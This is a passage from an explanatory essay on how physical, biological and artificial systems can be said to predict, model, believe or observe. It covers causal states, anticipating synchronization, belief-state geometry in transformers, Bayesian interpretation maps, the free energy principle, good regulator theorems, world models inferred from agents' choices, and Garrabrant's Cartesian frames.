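The experimental support is indirect too. *Direct measurement of nonequilibrium system entropy is consistent with Gibbs-Shannon form* (Gavrilov, Chétrite and Bechhoefer, 2017) measured the work needed to erase a fraction of a bit, using a microscopic particle held in water in a double-well trap. The results agreed with the entropy formula that the proof uses, but the experiment did not test the relation between wasted work and prediction.

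The proof also assumes that the system does not affect the signal. This assumption is reasonable for a molecule in an environment too large for it to noticeably affect, but it excludes a thermostat, which changes the temperature it responds to.

### Which pasts to tell apart

A system can sometimes reduce its nostalgia by remembering more. The table compares three signals: the one that flips one time in ten, one that repeats 0011 forever, and a series of fair coin tosses.

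| Signal | What the system keeps | Memory | Predictive power | Cost of nostalgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips one time in ten | Latest value | 1 bit | 0.53 bit | 0.33 kT |
| Flips one time in ten | Latest value, wrong one time in ten | 0.53 bit | 0.32 bit | 0.15 kT |
| Repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 | Latest value | 1 bit | 0 | 0.69 kT |
| Repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 | Last two values | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Fair coin | Latest value | 1 bit | 0 | 0.69 kT |

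In the repeating signal, a 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1, so the latest value alone doesn't help predict the next one. The last two values together determine it. Storing both doesn't increase I_mem, which measures only information about the present signal, but it raises I_pred to its maximum.

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced a general way to decide what a predictor should keep in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

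P(future | past) = P(future | past′).

A predictor that treats such pasts alike predicts just as well. The coin has one causal state because past tosses don't affect the next one. The signal that flips one time in ten has two, one for each possible latest value, and the repeating signal has four, one for each position in the cycle.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states are the smallest representation that predicts as accurately as possible. *What Is a Macrostate?* describes causal states as a partition of the possible pasts, and any other partition that predicts equally well only subdivides the causal states. A signal's statistical complexity is the uncertainty about which causal state it is in. This is 0 bits for the coin, 1 bit for the flipping signal and 2 bits for the repeating one. An observer may need time to find the causal state. Someone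 who has seen a single 0 from the repeating signal doesn't know whether it was the first or the second of the pair, but the next value shows which.

This gives a strict definition of optimal prediction, under which a system's state must determine the signal's causal state. A perfect copy of the flipping signal meets this definition and stores nothing superfluous, yet almost half of its memory is nostalgia. The system could reduce this nostalgia by copying less accurately, as in the second row of the table, but it would also predict less, so nostalgia is not always waste that a better design could remove.

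### A receiver that runs ahead

Neither definition requires a particular method of prediction. In anticipating synchronization, a driven system matches the future state of the system that drives it, although it receives no signal from the future.

Two counters illustrate the method. The transmitter counts up by one every second. The receiver starts at the same rate, but speeds up or slows down according to the difference between the transmitter's current reading and the receiver's reading two seconds ago. If both show 10, the receiver's earlier reading was 8, so it speeds up. It settles at one count per second when its reading from two seconds ago matches the transmitter's current reading. The receiver then stays two counts ahead, showing 12 when the transmitter shows 10.

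In 2000 the physicist Henning Voss showed that the same arrangement can work for chaotic systems, in which small differences grow so quickly that long-range forecasts fail. Stepp and Turvey (2009), in *On strong anticipation*, write it as

dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = f(y) + k(x − y_τ).

Here x and y are the states of the transmitter and receiver, y_τ is the receiver's state a time τ earlier, and k is the coupling strength. If the receiver is ahead by exactly τ, then y_τ = x, the last term disappears, and the receiver follows the same law as the transmitter. The lead cannot be too long, because the correction responds to an error that is τ old. The counters settle only if kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). Above that, the receiver overshoots by more each time.

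Lasers can be arranged differently, so that part of the transmitter's light returns to it after a delay and affects its later output, while the same light reaches the receiver almost immediately. In the simplest equations, the receiver therefore responds to this light before the transmitter does. In 2001, physicists observed a receiver's output leading the transmitter's in an experiment with two diode lasers. The lead did not depend on the feedback delay, although these equations imply that it should.

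In *Anticipating the response of excitable systems driven by random forcing*, Ciszak, Calvo, Masoller and their colleagues drove two model neurons, a transmitter and a receiver, with the same random noise. The receiver still anticipated the transmitter. Because the noise has no pattern to predict, the receiver must have anticipated how the transmitter would respond to noise that had already arrived.

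A perfectly synchronized receiver meets both definitions of prediction. Its state has high mutual information with the transmitter's future, and if the transmitter is deterministic and noise-free, that state determines everything the transmitter will do.

### Is there a model inside?

Many cognitive scientists hold that anticipation requires an internal model, which a person or animal runs forward to predict what will happen. The mathematician Daniel Dubois called this weak anticipation and contrasted it with strong anticipation, which arises from the system itself without a model. Stepp and Turvey argue that much of what organisms do is strong anticipation.

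One of Stepp and Turvey's examples is a baseball player catching a high ball. The player could use the ball's speed and direction to work out where it will land, or could run so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant rate, which leads to the right place without calculating where that is. Stepp and Turvey say that synchronized systems also work without such a calculation. Every change in these systems depends only on present and past states, and the coupling term is not a model of either system.

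Voss's receiver contains f, the transmitter's own law of motion, so it looks very much like a working model of the transmitter. Stepp and Turvey answer that the two laws need not match, since a simple oscillator anticipated a chaotic system in their simulations. But they also found that mismatched parameters made anticipation less reliable, and that the oscillator made a large error when the chaotic system abruptly changed course. Resemblance between the two systems therefore seems to help with prediction, even if it need not be exact.

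One way to test whether a receiver has a model is to disconnect it from the signal it tracks. Defenders of internal models, such as the philosopher Rick Grush, emphasise that a model can stand in for something absent. Voss's receiver can keep running alone because it has its own copy of f, and in Stepp and Turvey's simulations it stayed ahead for a while after being disconnected. Stepp and Turvey compare this to the daily rhythms that persist in plants and animals kept in constant darkness. In the simplest laser equations, a disconnected receiver decays to a steady state. By this test, Voss's receiver has something like a model and the laser receiver has none, though both run ahead while connected.

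Liu (2012), in *Intentionality of Strong Anticipation in Motor Behaviors*, takes the intermediate position that coupling to the environment makes anticipation possible and internal models make it more efficient. He compares an internal model to a coach working with a shooter who hits the target one time in ten. The coach simulates ten shots and tells the shooter to use the best. This improves the results, but the shooter still has to be able to shoot. *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* objects to internal-model theories because they cannot explain anticipation in lasers and circuits. That is a good argument against the claim that all anticipation needs a model, but it doesn't establish how people anticipate.

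### Belief states in transformers

Researchers can look for a model more directly in an artificial neural network, because they can read its entire internal state. The best-studied case is the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or symbol) in a sequence.

Suppose a sequence repeats a three-step cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. An observer knows this but doesn't know where in the cycle the sequence is. The observer's belief state is the probability it should assign to each position, given the digits so far.

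| Tokens seen | What may come next | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The 0, the 1 or the random digit, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | The 0 or the 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | The random digit, for certain | 1/2 | 0 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after, so an optimal predictor of the whole future must distinguish them. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), belief states correspond one-to-one with causal states unless the description of the process contains redundant hidden states.

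Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes of this kind. They used linear regression to estimate the correct belief state from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For one process with three hidden positions, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the estimates reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the estimates no longer reproduced the fractal.

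For a second process, many belief states shared the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

Bayesian updating revises a belief one token at a time, but a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention performs a modified version of the Bayesian update. They predicted the details of this modified update by adding the constraints of attention to the equations for optimal prediction.

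These networks had trained only on the process in question. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave six existing language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. Regression on the activations recovered the belief states with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the models' predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than regression alone, which can find information that a network never uses. But a belief state includes the next-token prediction, and the researchers acknowledge that this part alone could have caused the shift.

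Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows its hidden variables. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that might encode a belief, such as how likely the text is to be in the first, second or third person. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, the combination of features predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. Only one of the five also clearly affected the model's output when Levinson used it for steering, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

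In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) solved the problem of the unknown variable by adding a known one. He had a language model write ordinary-looking text while he nudged it towards one of eight features. The features were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random to one of its neighbours. He then trained a small transformer on the text. Regression recovered the correct belief about the active feature with an R² of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the active feature could change to any of the other seven, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first transformer's score therefore came from recognising the features in recent text, and the remaining 0.08 came from having learned how the active feature changes. The two transformers scored the same on passages before the first change, where that knowledge doesn't help.

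## A machine that counts coin flips: when internal states can be read as beliefs

Researchers looking for belief states in transformers usually knew which process had generated the data, so they could compare a network's activations with the correct beliefs. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts from the system alone and defines when we can consistently read its states as beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

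### The consistency condition

Their account has four parts:

- A machine has a set of states, a set of inputs and a rule for how each input changes its state. The rule may involve chance.
- A model describes a hidden world that produces the inputs. In the simplest case, the hidden feature h never changes, and the model gives the probability φ(s | h) of each input s.
- An interpretation map assigns to each state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y), which we read as the machine's belief about h.
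- The consistency condition requires the belief to change in the way that Bayes' rule prescribes.

In symbols, if the input s can take the machine from state y to state y′, then for every h

ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) φ(s | h) / P(s | y),

where P(s | y) is the average of φ(s | h) under the belief held in state y. If the hidden world changes over time, the model also gives the probability of its next state, and the new belief must be about that next state.

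The machine's rule is a physical fact that we can measure, but we choose the model and the interpretation map. Once we have chosen them, they either satisfy the condition or they don't.

### Two machines

The first machine has two counters, both starting at 1. A head adds 1 to the first counter and a tail adds 1 to the second. When the counters show i and j, we read the state as a belief about h, the coin's chance of landing heads. This belief is the distribution Beta(i, j), whose density is proportional to hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹. Its mean, i/(i + j), is also the probability, under this belief, that the next flip is a head.

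| Flips so far | Counters | Belief | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | Beta(1, 1), which is uniform | 1/2 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 4, 2 | Beta(4, 2) | 2/3 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 5, 2 | Beta(5, 2) | 5/7 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 4, 3 | Beta(4, 3) | 4/7 |

We can check the step from the second row to the third with Bayes' rule. The density of Beta(4, 2) is 20h³(1 − h). Multiplying it by h, the probability of a head, and dividing by 2/3, the average probability of a head, gives 30h⁴(1 − h), the density of Beta(5, 2). The machine makes this update by adding 1 to a counter. Statisticians use families of distributions like this one, called conjugate priors, because they replace a difficult calculation with a simple update.

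The second machine stores only one number, k, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can read it as deciding between two coins, one with a 3/4 chance of heads and one with a 1/4 chance, which were equally likely at the start. A head is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second. Each head therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first coin by 3, and each tail divides them by 3, so the belief in the first coin is

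3ᵏ / (1 + 3ᵏ).

(In the formula as printed, the beliefs in the two coins add up to only a half.) A lead of two heads means odds of 9 to 1, or a belief of 0.9. The probability of another head is then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. If a head comes up, Bayes' rule gives a belief of 0.675/0.7 = 0.964, or odds of 27 to 1, which matches the formula for a lead of three.

### Consistent but false

After 102 heads and 100 tails, the second machine still has odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the first coin. Anyone who had watched the flips would suspect a fair coin, but this interpretation doesn't include that possibility.

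If the coin is fair, the machine's beliefs become confident and wrong. After 10,000 flips, there is a 98 per cent chance that heads or tails will be ahead by at least four, in which case the beliefs favour one of the two false hypotheses by at least 81 to 1. The machine satisfies the consistency condition throughout, because the condition depends only on how the machine responds to its inputs, not on where they come from.

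Virgo and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may draw false conclusions in another, and they want their definition to apply in both. The first machine can also go wrong if heads and tails strictly alternate. It settles on a probability of about 1/2 for every flip, even though each flip determines the next. Its model treats the flips as independent, so it cannot learn the pattern. The definition is therefore one of belief, and we would have to add accuracy to make it a definition of knowledge.

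### Several interpretations of one machine

We could equally well read the second machine as deciding between coins with a 9/10 and a 1/10 chance of heads. Each head then multiplies the odds by 9, so a lead of two heads gives odds of 81 to 1. Any other pair of opposite biases works too.

The first machine has even more interpretations. We could read its counters as Beta(i + 10, j + 10), which means it starts with a strong belief that the coin is roughly fair. After three heads and a tail, the mean is 0.54 instead of 0.67. We could also subtract one counter from the other and use the second machine's interpretation, which gives odds of 9 to 1 between two coins. The machine behaves the same way under all these interpretations, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which is right. Virgo and colleagues suggest that we might be able to tell from the wider context, for example if we learn what the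 machine's designer intended.

### How noise removes beliefs

Many finite machines have only trivial interpretations, which assign the same belief to every state. Suppose a one-bit memory stores the result of the latest flip but makes an error one time in a million. After a head, the bit is almost always in the state "heads" but may be in the state "tails". Bayes' rule gives only one belief for a machine that has just received a head, so an interpretation must assign that belief to both states. If the memory never made errors, we could read its state as certainty about the latest flip.

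Virgo and colleagues prove this for every finite machine in which any input can lead from any state to any other. The probabilities make no difference, so an error rate of one in a million is as damaging as one in three, even though at the lower rate the faulty bit still has 0.99998 bit of mutual information with the latest flip. This is a serious weakness in a definition meant for physical systems, because random thermal motion can cause occasional errors in most real memories. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference, and these might solve the problem, but their 2021 paper doesn't provide them.

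The condition allows any new belief after an input that the old belief gave a probability of zero, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe in that case. In one example, a machine with three states starts in a state that represents uncertainty about which of two hidden states the world is in. Its first input moves it to a state that represents certainty. If it then receives the input that has zero probability under that belief, it can jump to another state at random without violating the condition.

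### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also assigns beliefs to physical states, but it derives them from the system's actual surroundings. It divides the world into external states, internal states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. If we know the state of the boundary, the internal state must give no further information about the external state. In the versions that Virgo and colleagues discuss, the system must also be in a steady state, meaning that the probabilities of its states don't change over time.

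We can then match internal states with external ones. Suppose that whenever an animal's skin is at 30 degrees, the air around it averages 15 degrees and the level of some chemical in its body averages 4 units. We read a level of 4 units as a belief about the air temperature, in the form of a bell curve centred on 15 degrees. This works only if each average level of the chemical corresponds to a single average air temperature.

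Friston and his colleagues argue that the internal states behave as if they were minimising

F = D(q ‖ p) − log p(s).

Here q is the belief, p is the belief Bayes' rule would give, D measures how far apart the two are, and p(s) is the probability of the sensory state s. F is called free energy by analogy with thermodynamic free energy. For a given sensory state, reducing F brings the belief closer to the Bayesian one.

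The beliefs of the machine that counts heads and tails follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the machine does not fit this framework if we treat the latest flip as its boundary. Someone who knows that the latest flip was a head can still learn much more about the coin from the counters, which might show 90 heads and 10 tails or the reverse, so the latest flip is not a Markov blanket. The counters also grow without limit, so there is no steady state.

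Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had already criticised the principle in 2021, showing that published definitions of the Markov blanket were not equivalent and giving counterexamples to the original argument that internal states perform inference. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that these points concerned an early formulation, and discussed how the groups of states may influence one another. Virgo and colleagues note that the statistical boundary is an assumption in a newer version, whereas an earlier one started from the direct influences between variables.

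Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined linear systems with random noise, which are among the simplest systems the principle might cover. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters that excluded the usual asymmetry between how a living thing senses its surroundings and how it acts on them. They also objected that a central step in the argument confuses how the average state changes with the average of how states change. Conor Heins and Da Costa responded by working out when a lack of direct connections between internal and external states produces a Markov blanket. Other defenders have since developed a version based on whole paths through time, which does not require a steady state.

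Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a more philosophical objection, arguing that the mathematics alone cannot justify treating Markov blankets as the real boundaries of organisms. Markov blankets began as a tool for simplifying calculations within a statistical model. Friston and other defenders replied that the free energy principle is a way of modelling systems as if they were making inferences. That reply brings the principle closer to Virgo and colleagues' view that beliefs are partly a matter of interpretation. But Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose any model that satisfies the consistency condition, while the free energy principle takes its model from the real environment.

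### Must a good controller be a model?

Another way to argue that a system has beliefs is to start from its success at a task. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates.

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible by minimising the outcome's entropy. If a regulator chose at random between responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. If it also avoids unnecessary randomness, it gives only one response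 to each state. Conant and Ashby count such a regulator as a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that just copied the state would qualify as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, add that a regulator could also qualify by doing the same thing in every state. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a heater that keeps a room at exactly 60 degrees in any weather produces an outcome with zero entropy.

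Wentworth proves a stronger result for a regulator that receives information in two stages. It sees some data, stores a summary, and later learns which decision it has to make. He shows that the summary must be equivalent to the Bayesian belief about the system if four conditions hold:

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal.
2. It has to keep the earlier information until it makes its decision.
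3. It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The possible decisions are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs, at least one decision would have a different best answer.

The two coins, with their 3/4 and 1/4 chances of heads, show why the variety matters. Suppose you watch some flips, and someone later offers you a bet that the coin is the first one. If the bet is always at even odds, you need to remember only whether heads or tails is ahead. But if you might have to risk £5 to win £1, you should accept only if you think the probability of the first coin is above 5/6. That probability is 3/4 when heads leads by one and 9/10 when it leads by two, so you need to distinguish the two leads. If any odds are possible, you need the exact lead, k. You don't need the separate numbers of heads and tails, so the second coin machine stores exactly what Wentworth's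 theorem requires.

### Cancelling a wave

The internal model principle is a family of results in control theory, dating from the 1970s. Roughly, they show that a controller that can cancel a whole class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever generates them.

For example, suppose a wave pushes a floating platform with strengths 0, 1, 0 and −1 in a repeating cycle. A controller can cancel the wave by pushing with strengths 0, −1, 0 and 1. When this works, the platform stays level, so a sensor on it gives the same reading at every step, and the controller can't use that reading to choose its next push. The controller therefore has to cycle through four internal states in time with the wave.

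Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a model as a function m that assigns every state of the environment to a state of the controller, using all of the controller's states. The two must also stay in step, so that for every environment state e

m(next state of e) = next state of m(e).

The principle needs strong assumptions. The controller must not affect the environment that generates the disturbance, and it must observe the full state of the thing it controls. The whole system must eventually reach the target states and stay there, wherever it starts. Further assumptions ensure that the controller then runs as if it had no inputs. Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate.

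Baltieri and colleagues prove that every model in the sense of the internal model principle also gives a consistent interpretation in terms of beliefs. A belief here is a set of possible states without probabilities, and each controller state stands for all the environment states that m assigns to it. The controller's beliefs change as the wave moves, but the latest observation never affects them, much as someone might always know the time by counting seconds without looking at a clock. The counting machine's beliefs do depend on the flips it receives, so Baltieri and colleagues consider an interpretation map a more general kind of model.

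### A thermostat and a doorstop

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) removes most of these assumptions. The agent needs only partial information about its environment, and its actions may affect it. An observer chooses a set of good situations, each made up of an agent state and an environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some of these situations form a regulating set, meaning that whenever the agent and its environment are in a situation in that set, their next situation is also in it.

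A thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 22 degrees. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. After each step, a sensor reads "warm" at 21 degrees or above and "cool" otherwise. The thermostat turns the heater off after "warm" and on after "cool".

| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
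| On | 19 | 20 | Cool | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Warm | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Cool | On |
| Off | 22 | 21 | Warm | Off |

Each row leads to another row of the table, so the four combinations of heater and temperature on the left form a regulating set. We can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22.

These beliefs change consistently. A thermostat that is heating a room at 19 or 20 degrees should expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads "warm", the temperature must be 21. The thermostat switches to "off", which stands for 21 or 22, so its belief is still true but less precise. Virgo and colleagues allow a system to forget in this way, as long as its new belief includes every temperature that is still possible.

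The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when we can read its states as consistent beliefs under which its goal is always met. The proof mostly restates one definition in terms of the other, because the belief in each state is the list of environment states that the regulating set pairs with it. A different regulating set gives different beliefs. For example, the second and third rows alone also form a regulating set, and if we use it to interpret the thermostat, its belief is always the exact temperature.

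The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. We can say that it always believes the door is open. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and don't think we need to take it seriously. At the other extreme, they imagine a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. They leave open how to measure where a system lies between the two. Without such a measure, the theorem shows that we can always interpret success at a task in terms of beliefs, but not that the interpretation tells us anything useful.

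### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

AI researchers use the term "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can refer to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system, and one can even view a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use the term for an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that we can work out such estimates from the choices of any sufficiently general agent.

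The method gives the agent goals that it can achieve in two ways. Suppose a robot can flip a coin that lands heads three times in four. We ask it to get either some number of heads in a row or a single tail. Before flipping, it must press one of two buttons to show which it will attempt. The chance of a tail is 0.25, which is lower than the chance of four heads (0.75⁴ = 0.32) but higher than the chance of five (0.24). A robot that always chooses the better option therefore tries for four heads but not for five. From these two choices, we can calculate that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.72 and 0.75.

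*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives this version. In the original proof, the agent chooses between getting at most r successes in n attempts and getting more than r. As r increases, an optimal agent switches from the second option to the first when r reaches the median number of successes, so the switching point reveals P. The goals work much like the setups of Wolpert's inference device, because each one corresponds to a yes-or-no question about P and the agent's first action gives the answer.

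The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Its chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps must also be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate is then at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

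The error is at most 0.087 when P = 0.75, goals have up to 101 steps, and the agent is at least half as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.5). The estimate is more accurate for agents that are more successful or can achieve longer goals.

If an agent can achieve only goals that concern the next step, we can't infer anything definite about any probability from its choices. To choose between two buttons, it needs to know only which one is more likely to work, not how likely either is to work.

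Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that such uneven ability is normal. They prove that if a suboptimal agent acts only on the current state and its goal, then for any δ below 1 the assumption fails for some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test each action and its result separately, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on the probability that the action produces that result. These tests show where an agent's implicit model is reliable, but the algorithm needs the true probability to check the agent against, so it can only confirm that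 an agent has learned a probability we already know.

Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below 1/2, and to agents that see only part of the environment's state, or none of it. A blind agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, because there is no time limit. Its only real decision is which button to press at the start, and it needs to know P to choose well. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. If goals were instead defined in terms of what the agent observes, as Cifuentes suggests, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment.

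Richens and colleagues show that the probabilities affect an agent's choices in enough detail for someone else to work out those probabilities. They do not claim that the agent uses its implicit model to plan, or that their theorem settles what the agent knows.

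## An agent with an umbrella and an agent seeking food: definitions by use

Two other definitions are based only on what a system can do with information. Under one, an agent observes a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. Under the other, a system's information is meaningful if it affects how well the system maintains its own existence.

### The umbrella matrix

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, represents an agent and its environment as a table. Each row is one of the agent's options, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each entry is the history that the option and the state produce. Formally, a Cartesian frame is a set of options A, a set of environment states E, and a function that maps each pair (a, e) to a history a · e.

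In his example, the weather is either rain or sun, and the agent decides whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

Let S be the set of histories in which it rains. The agent can observe whether it rains if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a such that, for every e,

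a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if it is not.

For any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must also have the option of doing a₀ when it rains and a₁ when it doesn't. If a₀ is "always" and a₁ is "never", the combination is to carry the umbrella only in rain, which is the third row. Swapping the two gives the fourth row. If a₀ is "only in rain" and a₁ is "only in sun", the combination is to carry the umbrella always. The table contains every choice for rain paired with every choice for sun, so the condition holds for all pairs of options.

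Without the two conditional options, the agent can still carry the umbrella always or never, but it cannot carry it only in rain, so it cannot observe whether it rains. Restoring only the third row is not enough, because the agent still cannot carry the umbrella only in sun.

The table doesn't represent eyes, a weather forecast or a belief about rain. Wolpert's forecaster has to give correct answers, whereas Garrabrant's agent only has to have the right options. Similarly, Wentworth's medieval smith must treat two kinds of iron alike until he can tell them apart.

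Garrabrant (2020) proves in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that an agent that observes whether it rains is equivalent to a team of two agents. One chooses what to do in rain and the other what to do in sun. Each has two options, so the team has 2 × 2 = 4 combined options, which are the four rows of the table. If the weather could be rain, sun or snow, an agent that observed which one occurred would need 2³ = 8 options.

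An agent that can observe two events can also observe whether both happen and whether at least one does. This brings back part of the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose an agent can observe which product of two primes it has received from a finite list. It can then observe whether the smaller factor is 83, because that event is a set of products on the list. The definition therefore assumes that the agent can do whatever arithmetic its conditional choices require.

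### Why an agent can't observe what it controls

In a Cartesian frame, an agent controls an event if it can both ensure and prevent the event. This means one row of the table must lie entirely inside the event and another entirely outside it. The agent in the example controls whether it has an umbrella. With all four options, it also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

Garrabrant proves that an agent cannot observe and control the same event. To observe whether it has the umbrella, the agent would need an option that amounts to "never carry it" when it has the umbrella and "always carry it" when it doesn't. No option can do this, for the same reason that the forecaster cannot predict a lamp wired to do the opposite of what she says.

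In the general proof, an agent that controls S has one row, a₀, entirely outside S and another, a₁, entirely inside it. To observe S, the agent would need an option that gives the history from a₀ if the result is in S and the history from a₁ if it is not. In any column, a result in S would then have to be the history from a₀, which is outside S, and a result outside S would have to be the history from a₁, which is in S. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent cannot observe S.

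The proof needs at least one column, so the only exception is an agent that has options but no possible environment, a case that matters mainly in the mathematics. If we require only that the agent can ensure an event, and not that it can also prevent it, inevitable events are a further exception. For example, it will either rain or not whatever the agent does, so the agent can ensure this and also trivially observe it.

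Wolpert, by contrast, allows knowledge through control. Under his definition, the planetarium operator knows that her dome is cloudy because she made it cloudy and answers correctly. In a Cartesian frame that includes both of her choices for the dome, she controls its appearance and so cannot observe it. If she first commits to showing cloud, we can draw a new frame with only the rows in which the dome is cloudy. Cloud is then inevitable, so she can observe it. The two definitions agree once the dome is fixed. Before that, Wolpert's requires her answer to be right, whereas Garrabrant's requires that she be able to adapt her choice to the dome's appearance, which makes no sense while her choice determines that appearance.

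*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's series, describes the theorem as a hint about time, because the facts an agent observes seem to come before the facts it controls.

The same post gives two cases in which the definition departs from ordinary usage.

In the first, the environment has a third possible state, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. If it does, all four options lead to the same history. The agent can therefore still combine any two of them, so it counts as able to observe whether the meteor strikes. It no longer controls anything, because it cannot ensure that it will exist.

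In the second case, the agent has only one option. Any two of its options are therefore the same, so it meets the condition for every event and observes everything. A lunar rock, if we treat it as an agent with one option, observes whether it is in sunlight. Garrabrant replies that, in this framework, an agent observes whatever it can make its choices depend on, and an agent without choices has nothing to adapt. Observing a fact is then evidence of ability only when the agent has more than one option that matters.

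It is also unclear how many options a machine has. A thermostat that always follows its wiring has one, so it observes everything, as the rock does. If we instead count the four ways someone could have wired it (always on, always off, on when cool, on when warm), it has four options and the same table as the agent with the umbrella. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) takes an agent's freedom to choose between actions as its starting point, so it cannot settle which description is right.

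### An agent that heats up

What an agent can observe also depends on how finely we describe the world. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and says whether the number is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then reply correctly or incorrectly. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking and stay cool. Or it can give either reply while wasting energy.

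If we ignore heat, the AI can observe whether the number is prime, because it can say anything in each case. It can't observe this if we include heat. It can say "prime" while staying cool, and it can say "not prime" while staying cool, but to do the first for primes and the second for other numbers, it would have to answer correctly without computing anything.

Finding something out nearly always changes something inside the agent. A sufficiently detailed description would include that change, and the agent would then fail the condition. A finer description therefore reduces observation under this definition, whereas it increased the knowledge of duck_master's rock by revealing more traces.

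### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information by the agent's survival rather than its options. It is the part of a system's information about its surroundings that the system needs to keep existing. They call mutual information alone syntactic because it measures correlation regardless of what the correlation does for the system.

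Their test compares what happens with what would happen if the system's state were unrelated to its surroundings. To scramble the information completely in a large imagined population of systems, each in its own environment, we reassign the environments at random. This removes any correlation between systems and environments but leaves the mix of systems, the mix of environments and the laws they follow unchanged.

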